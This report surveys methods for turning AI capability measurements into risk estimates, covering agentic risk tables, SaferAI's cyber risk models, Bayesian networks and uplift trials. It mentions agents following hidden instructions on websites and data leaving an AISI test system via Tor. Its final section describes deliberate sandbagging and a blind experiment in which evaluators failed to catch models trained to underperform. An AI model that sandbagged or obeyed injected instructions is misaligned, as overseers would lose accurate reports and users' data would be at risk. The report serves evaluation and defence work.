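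$$2^{15} = 32{,}768 \qquad\qquad 2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$$

One person spending a minute on each combination would need about 14 working weeks for the shorter list and about two billion years for the longer one. Scoring each capability at one of six levels, from 0 to 5, creates far more combinations, so even 15 capabilities have about 470 billion possible profiles.

Analysts could skip many of the combinations. If a combination enables a harm, any larger combination that contains it does too, so they need to find only the smallest ones. They could also limit the search to combinations of up to three capabilities, which leaves 20,875 combinations even for a list of 50 capabilities. But that would miss any harms that require four or more capabilities, and complex attacks may well be among them.

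Nobody seems to have carried out the proposal. Its author suggests that a research team, AI tools or volunteers could do the analysis, and says that finding it intractable would also be informative.

More fundamentally, the proposal leaves out knowledge and physical abilities. Knowledge is harmless unless something can process or act on it, as the post argues, but it still matters. OpenAI's biology tests focus on tacit laboratory knowledge because the company thinks novices lack it. Two systems could have the same cognitive capabilities and pose very different biological risks because one has much more knowledge of virology.

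For an existing system, analysts can ask what a system with its capability profile could do, instead of examining every combination. When a new version gains a level in one capability, they can concentrate on harms for which that capability was the bottleneck. The hazard taxonomy in PRA for AI is designed to let assessors work from capabilities to harms and from harms back to capabilities. Using both directions seems better than choosing one, since known attacks show which capabilities a harm requires, and starting from capabilities may reveal combinations that known attacks don't cover.

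### A working table for AI agents

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework is a more modest capability-first table that organisations can already use. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a paper from GovTech and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, presents the framework for organisations that build or use AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools.

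The framework lists 13 capabilities, 46 risks and 88 controls. Of the risks, 28 come from the capabilities. The other 18 come from an agent's components, such as its memory, and from the design of the whole system. (An earlier online version from GovTech listed 45 capability risks, so the numbers depend on the edition.) These examples show how the table works:

| Capability | Risk | Controls |
|---|---|---|
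| Internet and search access | A malicious website contains hidden instructions that the agent follows | Screen inputs for such instructions; use a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages |
| File and data management | The agent deletes or overwrites files | Require human approval for destructive changes; keep recoverable versions |
| Business transactions | The agent makes an unauthorised transaction | Require the user to confirm it first |

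An organisation first identifies its agent's capabilities, then looks up the associated risks. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and keeps those that meet its chosen minimum scores. Finally, it adopts the matching controls. Some controls are mandatory, some are standard practice that organisations can adapt, and the rest are for high-risk systems.

Khoo and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary company with a research agent that searches the web and writes reports. The company keeps only risks that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. Hidden instructions on websites score 4 and 5, so the company has to address them. Using a compromised language model scores 3 and 1, so the company drops that risk. It narrows 38 possible risks to ten, with 17 controls.

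These counts don't match the published table. The list ends at 46, but the example includes risks numbered 53 and 54, and a second example has 48 applicable risks. The counts may come from an earlier version. A more serious weakness of the method is that the research agent's thresholds would exclude a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. That would make it a bad way to screen for catastrophes, though it may be acceptable for an office tool.

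Khoo and colleagues' framework uses "capability" to mean an action an agent can carry out with its tools and resources, which differs from the meaning in most ability tables. Internet access therefore counts as a capability, although Sharkey and colleagues would class it as an affordance. The capabilities have no levels, so the table shows what an organisation allows an agent to do rather than how well the agent can do it.

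The table's biggest limitation here is that it links each capability risk to a single capability, so every requirement set in the formula has only one entry. But some harms need a combination. For example, an agent can leak private files to outsiders only if it can both read the files and communicate with outsiders. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge such combined risks but leave them among the "residual" risks that organisations must assess for themselves. Thirteen capabilities make only 78 pairs, so checking the pairs would be a manageable improvement.

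The framework has not yet been evaluated empirically, and its creators say it would benefit from this. It could still complement Singapore's January 2026 national framework for agentic AI. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the national framework groups risks by their consequences, such as unauthorised actions and data breaches. GovTech's table can help an organisation identify which of an agent's capabilities might lead to these consequences.

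### When people supply the missing capabilities

The main objection to Irregular's rule is that a system rarely acts alone. Its user may have the capability it lacks, so the level a system needs to make a harm possible depends on the user.

CSIS describes this dependence using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The actor's ladder is the expertise and resources they can use to reach the gate, and AI can add missing rungs. A state or a criminal organisation starts with much of the ladder already built, while a novice may have almost none.

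The formula can include the actor. If $h_k$ is the actor's own level on capability $k$, a simple version is

$$\text{the threat is feasible} \iff \bigvee_{j}\ \bigwedge_{k}\ \big(\max(c_k, h_k) \ge r_{jk}\big)$$

For each capability, this uses the higher of the system's level and the actor's. The table below applies it to the system at (4, 2, 1) and the same two requirement sets, (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 3).

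| Actor | Actor's own levels | Combined levels | Is the threat feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | (0, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 1) | No |
| Expert | (1, 3, 2) | (4, 3, 2) | Only with the system |
| State programme | (4, 3, 3) | (4, 3, 3) | With or without the system |

Neither the system nor the expert meets either set alone, but together they meet Set 1. Even with the system, the novice can't carry out the threat, and the state programme could already do so without it. Anyone who applied the original rule and declared the system safe would be wrong, because the expert can use it to carry out the threat.

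Taking the higher of the two levels as the combined level is a simplification. A novice may not understand a system's advice or notice when it is wrong, in which case this overestimates what they can do together. This may be one reason why better written protocols don't necessarily lead to success in the laboratory. But a person and a system that are both at level 2 might reach level 3 by checking each other's work. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, which measures the combined ability directly.

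Some of the requirements CSIS lists aren't abilities, such as money, materials, access and distribution networks. A higher score on a test can't replace a missing laboratory. For example, researchers reported in 2026 that they had used AI models to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs and got 16 working viruses. CSIS points out that this required experts, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so the result is much stronger evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do with AI than of what a novice could do.

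The rule still holds despite this objection, but analysts need separate sets of requirements for different actors. The expert in the table already has enough of Y, so the system only needs to supply X at level 4 or Z at level 3. The original requirements still apply to the novice. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises developers to state which skills, tools and resources an attack requires and how capable different attackers are. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) also distinguishes between actors, from specialised criminals and cybersecurity experts to states and AI models acting autonomously.

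Labels such as "novice" and "expert" are only a rough guide, though. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines real attacks in which people used AI. Its findings challenge the assumption that attackers who are more technically sophisticated, or who use a wider range of techniques, pose more risk. Analysts should therefore consider which requirements an actor can meet, not just how skilled the actor is.

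For a fully autonomous system, nobody supplies the missing capabilities, so every $h_k$ is zero and the formula reduces to Irregular's original rule. That rule therefore suits Irregular's example of autonomous cyber agents better than it suits misuse by people. The models that broke into Hugging Face were close to fully autonomous. CSIS says they climbed much of the cyber ladder autonomously, although people may have given them their underlying objectives.

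The required capability levels also depend on the target. Touzet and colleagues warn that analyses based on capabilities often miss attackers' behaviour and differences between targets. Attacking a well-defended network takes more capability than attacking a neglected one, and defenders can raise the required levels by fixing flaws, perhaps with the same AI that attackers use. Each set of requirements should therefore include a date and a description of the target, since a system that meets them today may fall short after the defences improve.

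Even with the actor and target included, the formula shows only whether a harm is possible. CSIS also asks evaluators to record changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment. A criminal group that can already run ten scams a week might use AI to run a thousand. The formula would give the same result before and after, although the group could now harm far more people.

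## Turning a capability record into an estimate of risk

Requirement sets show which harms are possible, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how likely those harms are and how bad they would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, either of which could guide the decision. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High level, is a level of ability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

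Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, so capability thresholds for cyber and biology may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone intending it. A risk threshold expressed in deaths or dollars would apply the same limit to both.

The paper still recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of risk are so uncertain. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A company could also use the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. Using risk estimates also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves hard judgments such as how much to value a human life. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because any company that releases a model already accepts some level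 of risk, even if it never states that level.

As a compromise, the paper proposes that developers first choose a risk threshold, then work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed it, and set the capability threshold at that level. To do this, they need a way to calculate risk from capability.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed six-step method for this calculation in December 2025 in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

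The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. SaferAI's example lists produce 560 combinations. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past, are realistic, and would probably become worse with AI. Their nine scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state running a top-priority espionage operation.

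In the second step, analysts break each scenario into four risk factors: the number of attackers ($N$), the attempts each one makes per year ($A$), the chance that an attempt succeeds ($P$), and the damage from each success ($D$). The expected yearly harm is

$$H = N \times A \times P \times D, \qquad P = \prod_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ of the attack once the earlier steps have succeeded. If every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, the product gives a yes-or-no answer, as a requirement set does. Values in between allow for a system that makes a step easier without guaranteeing it.

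SaferAI takes the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that divides cyberattacks into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. Analysts include a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. An attacker can sometimes try several methods for the same step. If two independent methods have a 50% and a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 70%.

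The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful AI. Analysts use crime statistics, case studies and incident reports, then ask a specialist to review the numbers. To test this review, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

Fourth, analysts choose key risk indicators, measurable quantities that serve as evidence for the risk factors. SaferAI considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Uplift trials would give more direct evidence, but their results soon go out of date.

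The fifth step connects the benchmarks to the risk factors. Experts imagine that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate each risk factor for attackers with full access to that system, such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss their answers with each other, and revise them.

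Finally, analysts combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of expected yearly harm. Developers and regulators can then make claims such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion", and compare them with a risk threshold.

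### A worked example

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt an attack twice a year. The attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and does $1 million of damage if it works. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.2, so on average the groups succeed 40 times a year and cause $40 million of damage.

Suppose an AI system raises the chance of success to 0.7 at the second step and 0.6 at the third. The chance of completing the attack rises to 0.336, and yearly damage rises to $67.2 million. Together, these two modest improvements increase damage by 68%, because gains at different steps multiply.

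Improving the first step would matter less. If AI made that step certain to succeed, damage would rise only to $50 million, whereas making the second step certain would double it to $80 million.

A developer could use these numbers to set a capability threshold. If its risk threshold is $20 million of added harm a year, a system that improves only the second step is acceptable, since it adds $16 million. A system that improves both steps adds $27.2 million, which exceeds the risk threshold. The developer should therefore set the capability threshold at the point where tests show that a system can help this much with both steps.

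AI may affect the other factors too. If it attracts 20 more groups and lets each group make an average of 2.5 attempts, damage reaches $100.8 million, about two and a half times the baseline. Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's share of the rise by comparing the logarithms of the increases, which add up even though the increases multiply. In this example, the higher chance of success accounts for 56% of the rise, the extra attempts for 24%, and the extra groups for 20%.

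The example uses single numbers, but real estimates are ranges, and using only the best guesses can make the total far too low. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution with the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest possible value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely to be $1 million but could be anything from $0.4 million to $7.6 million. The mean is then $2 million, so expected yearly damage before AI is $80 million instead of $40 million, even though the best guess is still $1 million per attack.

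### What the nine cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models' estimates of yearly damage were higher when attackers used the best AI of late 2025 than when they had no useful AI. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks.

The largest increase with late-2025 AI was in the simplest scenario, in which an amateur uses phishing (deceptive messages) to get into a company's email and alter an invoice. AI can help this attacker research victims and write personalised messages. Across all nine scenarios, though, the increase didn't depend consistently on how skilled the attackers were.

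No single factor explains the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main one, partly because the estimates assume that the police are more likely to detect attackers who try more often, and that infrastructure limits how often attackers can try.

The report also compares small and large targets to see whether AI would help attackers move up to larger ones. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment, the number of groups attacking small companies increased, but the number attacking large companies changed little. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

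With late-2025 AI, expected damage fell instead of rising in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. SaferAI used AI models to simulate the experts for these scenarios, and one reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools would mislead or hinder attackers. But expected damage also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline is the damage estimate above, with a best guess of $1 million and a mean of $2 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.6 million to $1.8 million, the mean falls to $1.2 million. The total then falls even though the expert thinks the most likely damage has risen. These two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI makes attackers less effective.

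"Late-2025 AI" in these models means a system that solves about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a real browser and operating system suggest the best AI systems are now much closer to the hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. The estimates for that hypothetical AI are therefore probably more relevant today, but they are also less certain. Murray and colleagues present all their numbers as illustrations and advise against using them directly for decisions.

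### How far the experts disagreed

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten risk factors at each of five levels of AI capability, then revise those 50 estimates after a discussion.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance of completing each step, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so it was greatest for the most capable AI, for which developers most need an estimate.

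Some experts also seemed overconfident. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The researchers measured whether experts did this with a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened as their best guesses moved further from the group average. The experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Another gave a value only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had ignored it.

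For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These estimates are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers and the damage per attack are each 70% too low, the total is 91% too low. The human experts' estimates of the overall increase in risk were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

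Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts are closer to the truth, but the results for the eight scenarios without human estimates may seriously understate the risk. Even comparisons between those scenarios are reliable only if the simulated experts are wrong by a similar factor in each.

### Why two benchmarks are too few

Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving an attacker access or information). So the largest modeled increase, in amateur phishing, depends on inferring how well AI can deceive people from how well it solves hacking tasks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

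SaferAI also links each risk factor to only one benchmark, which Murray and colleagues call insufficient for complex capabilities in their methodology paper. But adding benchmarks quickly increases the number of estimates needed. With five levels per benchmark, one benchmark requires five estimates per factor, while two require 25 if every combination is estimated. It may be better to infer a few general abilities from many benchmarks first, then ask experts how those abilities affect risk. Murray and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.

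Even with better benchmarks, the structure of the risk model would still matter. Breaking an attack into steps makes each question easier and shows where experts disagree. But analysts must choose which routes to model, and they will miss some that an expert might have considered if asked about the attack as a whole. It would be useful to ask experts to estimate the total risk directly as well. If their estimate differs widely from the model's, either the experts' overall judgment is wrong or the model has left out something important.

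The current models leave out feedback between factors. They treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although an easier and more profitable crime should attract more criminals. This makes the estimates too low. The models also assume that defences stay the same, although companies that lose more money will probably spend more on security, and defenders can use AI too. This makes the estimates too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

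The method also handles rare catastrophes poorly, because the simulated distribution describes how unsure experts are about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. A scenario that causes $10 million of damage in most years and $10 billion once a century has an average of about $110 million, but a government could learn little from that average about how to prepare for the bad year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

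The method's main advantage over a written threshold is that its predictions can be proved wrong. One of the ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in the number of attacks per group once AI can do everything in BountyBench. SaferAI expects the rise to be big enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, the model should be revised. If a developer says only that a system provides "significant" help, that claim would be much harder to disprove. SaferAI also wants to predict the results of cyber uplift studies before they take place, which would be a cleaner test because many things change at once in the real world.

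### Updating an estimate with Bayesian networks

SaferAI stores its cyber models as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact or quantity and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. Analysts can change their estimate for one node and recalculate everything that depends on it.

In a small invented network for phishing, one node is whether an AI model can write convincing personal messages, which analysts think is 70% likely. An arrow leads to a second node, whether a recipient falls for a message. The chance of that is 20% if the model has the ability and 10% if it doesn't, so the overall chance is 17%. If a new test raises the analysts' confidence that the model has the ability to 95%, the overall chance rises to 19.5%.

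The calculation also works in reverse. If a recipient falls for a message, the probability that the model has the ability rises from 70% to 82%. SaferAI's networks can't do all such calculations, because the researchers left out many links between steps to reduce the number of estimates. The networks give the overall chance of a successful attack but not, for example, the chance of success at one step given success at another.

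In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using such networks to set risk thresholds for cyber threats. Their paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argues that many existing thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence. It calls for quantitative thresholds, even if they are uncertain, so that developers can tell when they are approaching one. The networks would combine different kinds of evidence, including benchmarks and attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour.

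Two incidents from 2025 show why estimates need frequent updates. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. By November, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. An estimate from the start of the year would have been wrong by the end of it if it assumed that unskilled criminals couldn't run complex attacks or that people directed each stage.

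In a case study, Jackson and colleagues break phishing down into variables that analysts can measure. They discuss how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, the automation of attacks and the number of messages. They also cover defensive AI tools, which SaferAI's models leave out. The case study demonstrates the method and doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

A network's result is only as reliable as the numbers in it. In the invented example, the 20% and 10% would have to come from experiments, crime data or expert opinion. The network's advantage is that readers can see and challenge both numbers.

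### Many hazards in coarse bands

SaferAI spent months of expert time on a few scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers many more hazards and requires much less precision. Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods, long used in the nuclear industry, for tracing the ways a system could fail and estimating the chance of each.

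Assessors work through a taxonomy of the AI system's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances to identify possible hazards, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. Murray and colleagues warn that this could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. If these are 90%, 1% and 10%, the result is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100. Assessors report a wide band, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, rather than an exact figure. They also grade severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and use it with the likelihood band to find a risk level on a ten-level scale.

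Wide bands suit the quality of the evidence because assessors can agree on a band even when they disagree about the exact numbers. For example, if the chance that the capability exists were 45% instead of 90%, the result would be about 1 in 2,200, still in the same band.

But a wide band can hide a real change. In the worked example above, AI raised yearly damage from $40 million to $67.2 million. Both numbers fall in a band from $10 million to $100 million, so an estimate using that band would show no change, even though the increase exceeded the developer's risk threshold.

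The framework also includes a bottleneck analysis, which matters even more when the bands are wide. Modest help at an easy step will rarely move a scenario to another band, but removing a bottleneck can. If AI raises the chance of completing the hardest step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the overall likelihood becomes 500 times as high and moves up two or three bands.

A report card then summarises the results. It is useful for deciding which hazards to examine more closely, including ones nobody has modelled in detail. But a release decision shouldn't rest on a grade alone, because two hazards with the same grade may differ in risk by a factor of ten. It makes sense to use this broad method first, then apply one like SaferAI's to the scenarios with the highest grades.

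### Indices that combine capability and safety

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs a monitoring platform with a simpler estimate, an index that combines a model's capability score with a safety score. The index is easy to calculate for many models, and it reflects the sensible idea that a dangerous ability matters less if people can't easily use it for harm. But any such index has to assume that a certain amount of safety makes up for a certain amount of capability.

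For example, an index could multiply capability by the share of safety that is missing, with both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Capability | Safety | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 90 × 0.10 = 9 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 10 × 0.90 = 9 |

Both models have an index of 9, but Model A could help an attacker a great deal and usually refuses, while Model B does almost anything users ask but can barely help an attacker. If someone finds a reliable way around A's refusals, A's safety score against that person falls to zero and its index rises to 90, whereas B's index can never exceed 10.

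The index assumes that the safety score will still be accurate when people try to misuse the model. It may not be if developers publish the model's weights, because users can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. In that case, the capability score alone is a better guide to risk.

Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, because determined people can still get around the safeguards on leading models. They suggest that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets this access. That probability would have a clearer meaning than a safety score, but it should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If half of the attackers in the worked example get access to the AI, the expected damage is $53.6 million, which is the baseline of $40 million plus half of the extra $27.2 million. Halving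 the total of $67.2 million would give $33.6 million, which is too low because safeguards on an AI model don't stop crimes that people commit without it.

Such an index also leaves out the number of attackers and the damage they could do, so equal values for cyber and biology needn't mean equal risk. Because neither score is a probability, a model with an index of 20 isn't necessarily twice as risky as one with 10. The index is best for tracking how models change over time, with both scores shown next to it so readers can tell whether a drop came from lower capability or better safeguards.

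### A laboratory test of the link

All of these methods assume that a system with higher scores gives attackers more practical help. The 153-participant laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this assumption for biology. Among novices with AI, 5.2% completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the groups differed by only about one person. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely, having no effect, or nearly tripling it. In SaferAI's formula, doubling the chance of success would double the expected harm even if nothing else changed.

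The trial found so few successes because completing a sequence is much harder than completing any one task. In a hypothetical sequence of five tasks, a 58% chance of success at each gives a 6.6% chance of completing them all. If AI raised the chance at each task to 65%, the chance of completing the sequence would be 11.6%, an increase of more than three-quarters. A trial of this size would probably miss an increase of that size. Results for each task are more sensitive, so researchers should report them alongside the completion rate.

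The trial does provide evidence against large effects. If AI had improved the odds of completing the laboratory work by the factor of 4.7 that CSIS cites for protocol writing, the 6.6% completion rate should have risen to about 25%. The upper end of the 95% interval for the group with AI is only about 13%, so the gain in protocol writing didn't carry over in full to the laboratory.

The result applies to the people and models in the trial. Experts might benefit more or less than novices, and a determined attacker might work longer than a trial allows. Because the models date from mid-2025, the trial doesn't settle whether OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology is correct. A trial with newer models would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

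## When the recorded level is wrong

All of these estimates depend on the values in the capability matrix, and a value can be wrong even when the evaluator reports the test fully and honestly. If it is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If it is too high, the developer may restrict a useful model unnecessarily, or conclude that a new model is more capable than earlier ones when it isn't.

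### Tests that end too soon

An evaluator can underestimate a model by stopping the test too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much difference this makes. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same harness. Each model got a large token budget, summaries of its earlier work when the conversation grew too long, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In only one of the two conditions, the model learned whether each answer was correct. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

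| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
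| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The usual budgets for the software benchmarks are already high, so the small gains there don't mean that budget is unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

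To check whether a test ended too soon, evaluators can see if the score was still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget $B$ with the score at half of it:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the score, and $g$ is roughly how many points the model would gain from ten times the budget if it kept improving at the same rate. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, $g$ is about 10, so 43% is a lower bound on what the model can score. The researchers treat a value below 1 as a plateau. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit, and so were all ten that AISI had tested on a set of short cyber tasks. A plateau shows only that more tokens don't help in that set-up, since a different harness might raise the score.

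Small token budgets lower the recorded level most for long tasks. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set took a person 12 hours when AISI described the set in May. But the true figure could be much lower and still be several times the 2-hour estimate.

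Letting models submit more than one answer also raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. These gains count a task as solved if any submission was right, which overstates the benefit to a user who can't tell which one that was. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback on whether the answers were correct and 9.3 without it. The score to record in a matrix therefore depends on the threat. Someone breaking into a server usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, but a novice following laboratory advice may not find out for weeks.

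Larger budgets are affordable, at least for short cyber tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have missed those successes. However, costs grow quickly because each similar gain in points requires doubling the budget again.

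AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. Suppose a $2 run succeeds 5% of the time, a $10 run 30% and a $25 run 35%. The costs per success are $40, $33 and $71, so the $10 budget is best by this measure. The measure makes sense for predicting what ordinary criminals would spend. For a harm where one success would be catastrophic, the 35% success rate is more relevant, since a state might be willing to pay the difference.

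Budget is only one part of elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that compares the gains from better prompts, tools and harnesses to those from using 5 to 20 times as much computation in training. The protocol is a checklist that includes fixing obvious failures, trying all the prompting techniques that might help, and reporting the ones that didn't. Following it makes careless underestimates less likely. But two extra harness features greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and nobody can show that a better harness doesn't exist, so every entry for a model's full ability is a lower bound.

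### Refusals that look like inability

If a model refuses a dangerous task, its score is weak evidence of whether it could have done the task. Developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which have had less or no training to refuse. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The finished model refused, but the helpful-only version tried and was well below the necessary level. Anthropic could then record a low capability instead of a refusal. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model's helpful-only version was better than Opus 5 at planning and running such a campaign.

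Testing a helpful-only version of the model gives a much more precise measurement than OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as correct, which yields only an upper bound. The measurement is still imperfect because the helpful-only version differs slightly from the public model. Most outsiders can't check the result because they have no access to such versions.

Testing without safeguards is also dangerous. In August 2026, AISI described an evaluation where it had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access, to give the models the same conditions as a capable human attacker. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Evaluators who want realistic conditions also need strong containment.

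Partial refusals are harder to spot, since a model may give a vague or unhelpful answer without saying that it is declining. According to extracts in Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests of that model, including some from a helpful-only version. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check them for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort. This costs little, but a grader can easily mistake a deliberate error for an accidental one, especially on questions it can't answer itself.

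### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means that a model conceals its ability during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind experiment to test whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models, training two to score below their ability on some tests. The other three did not sandbag, but had unusual behaviors or other features that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people then tried to identify the two sandbaggers.

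| Stage | Methods allowed | Time limit | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts, measuring internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Further training as well | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

The evaluators did worse than chance. In the first stage they suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for release was a sandbagger. Measurements of internal activity pointed to the right answer for that model, but they also raised false alarms about others, and the evaluators didn't trust them.

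Training worked far better at restoring ability than at identifying sandbaggers. After training on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full level. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The evaluators also ran out of time before they could try the training on every model and test.

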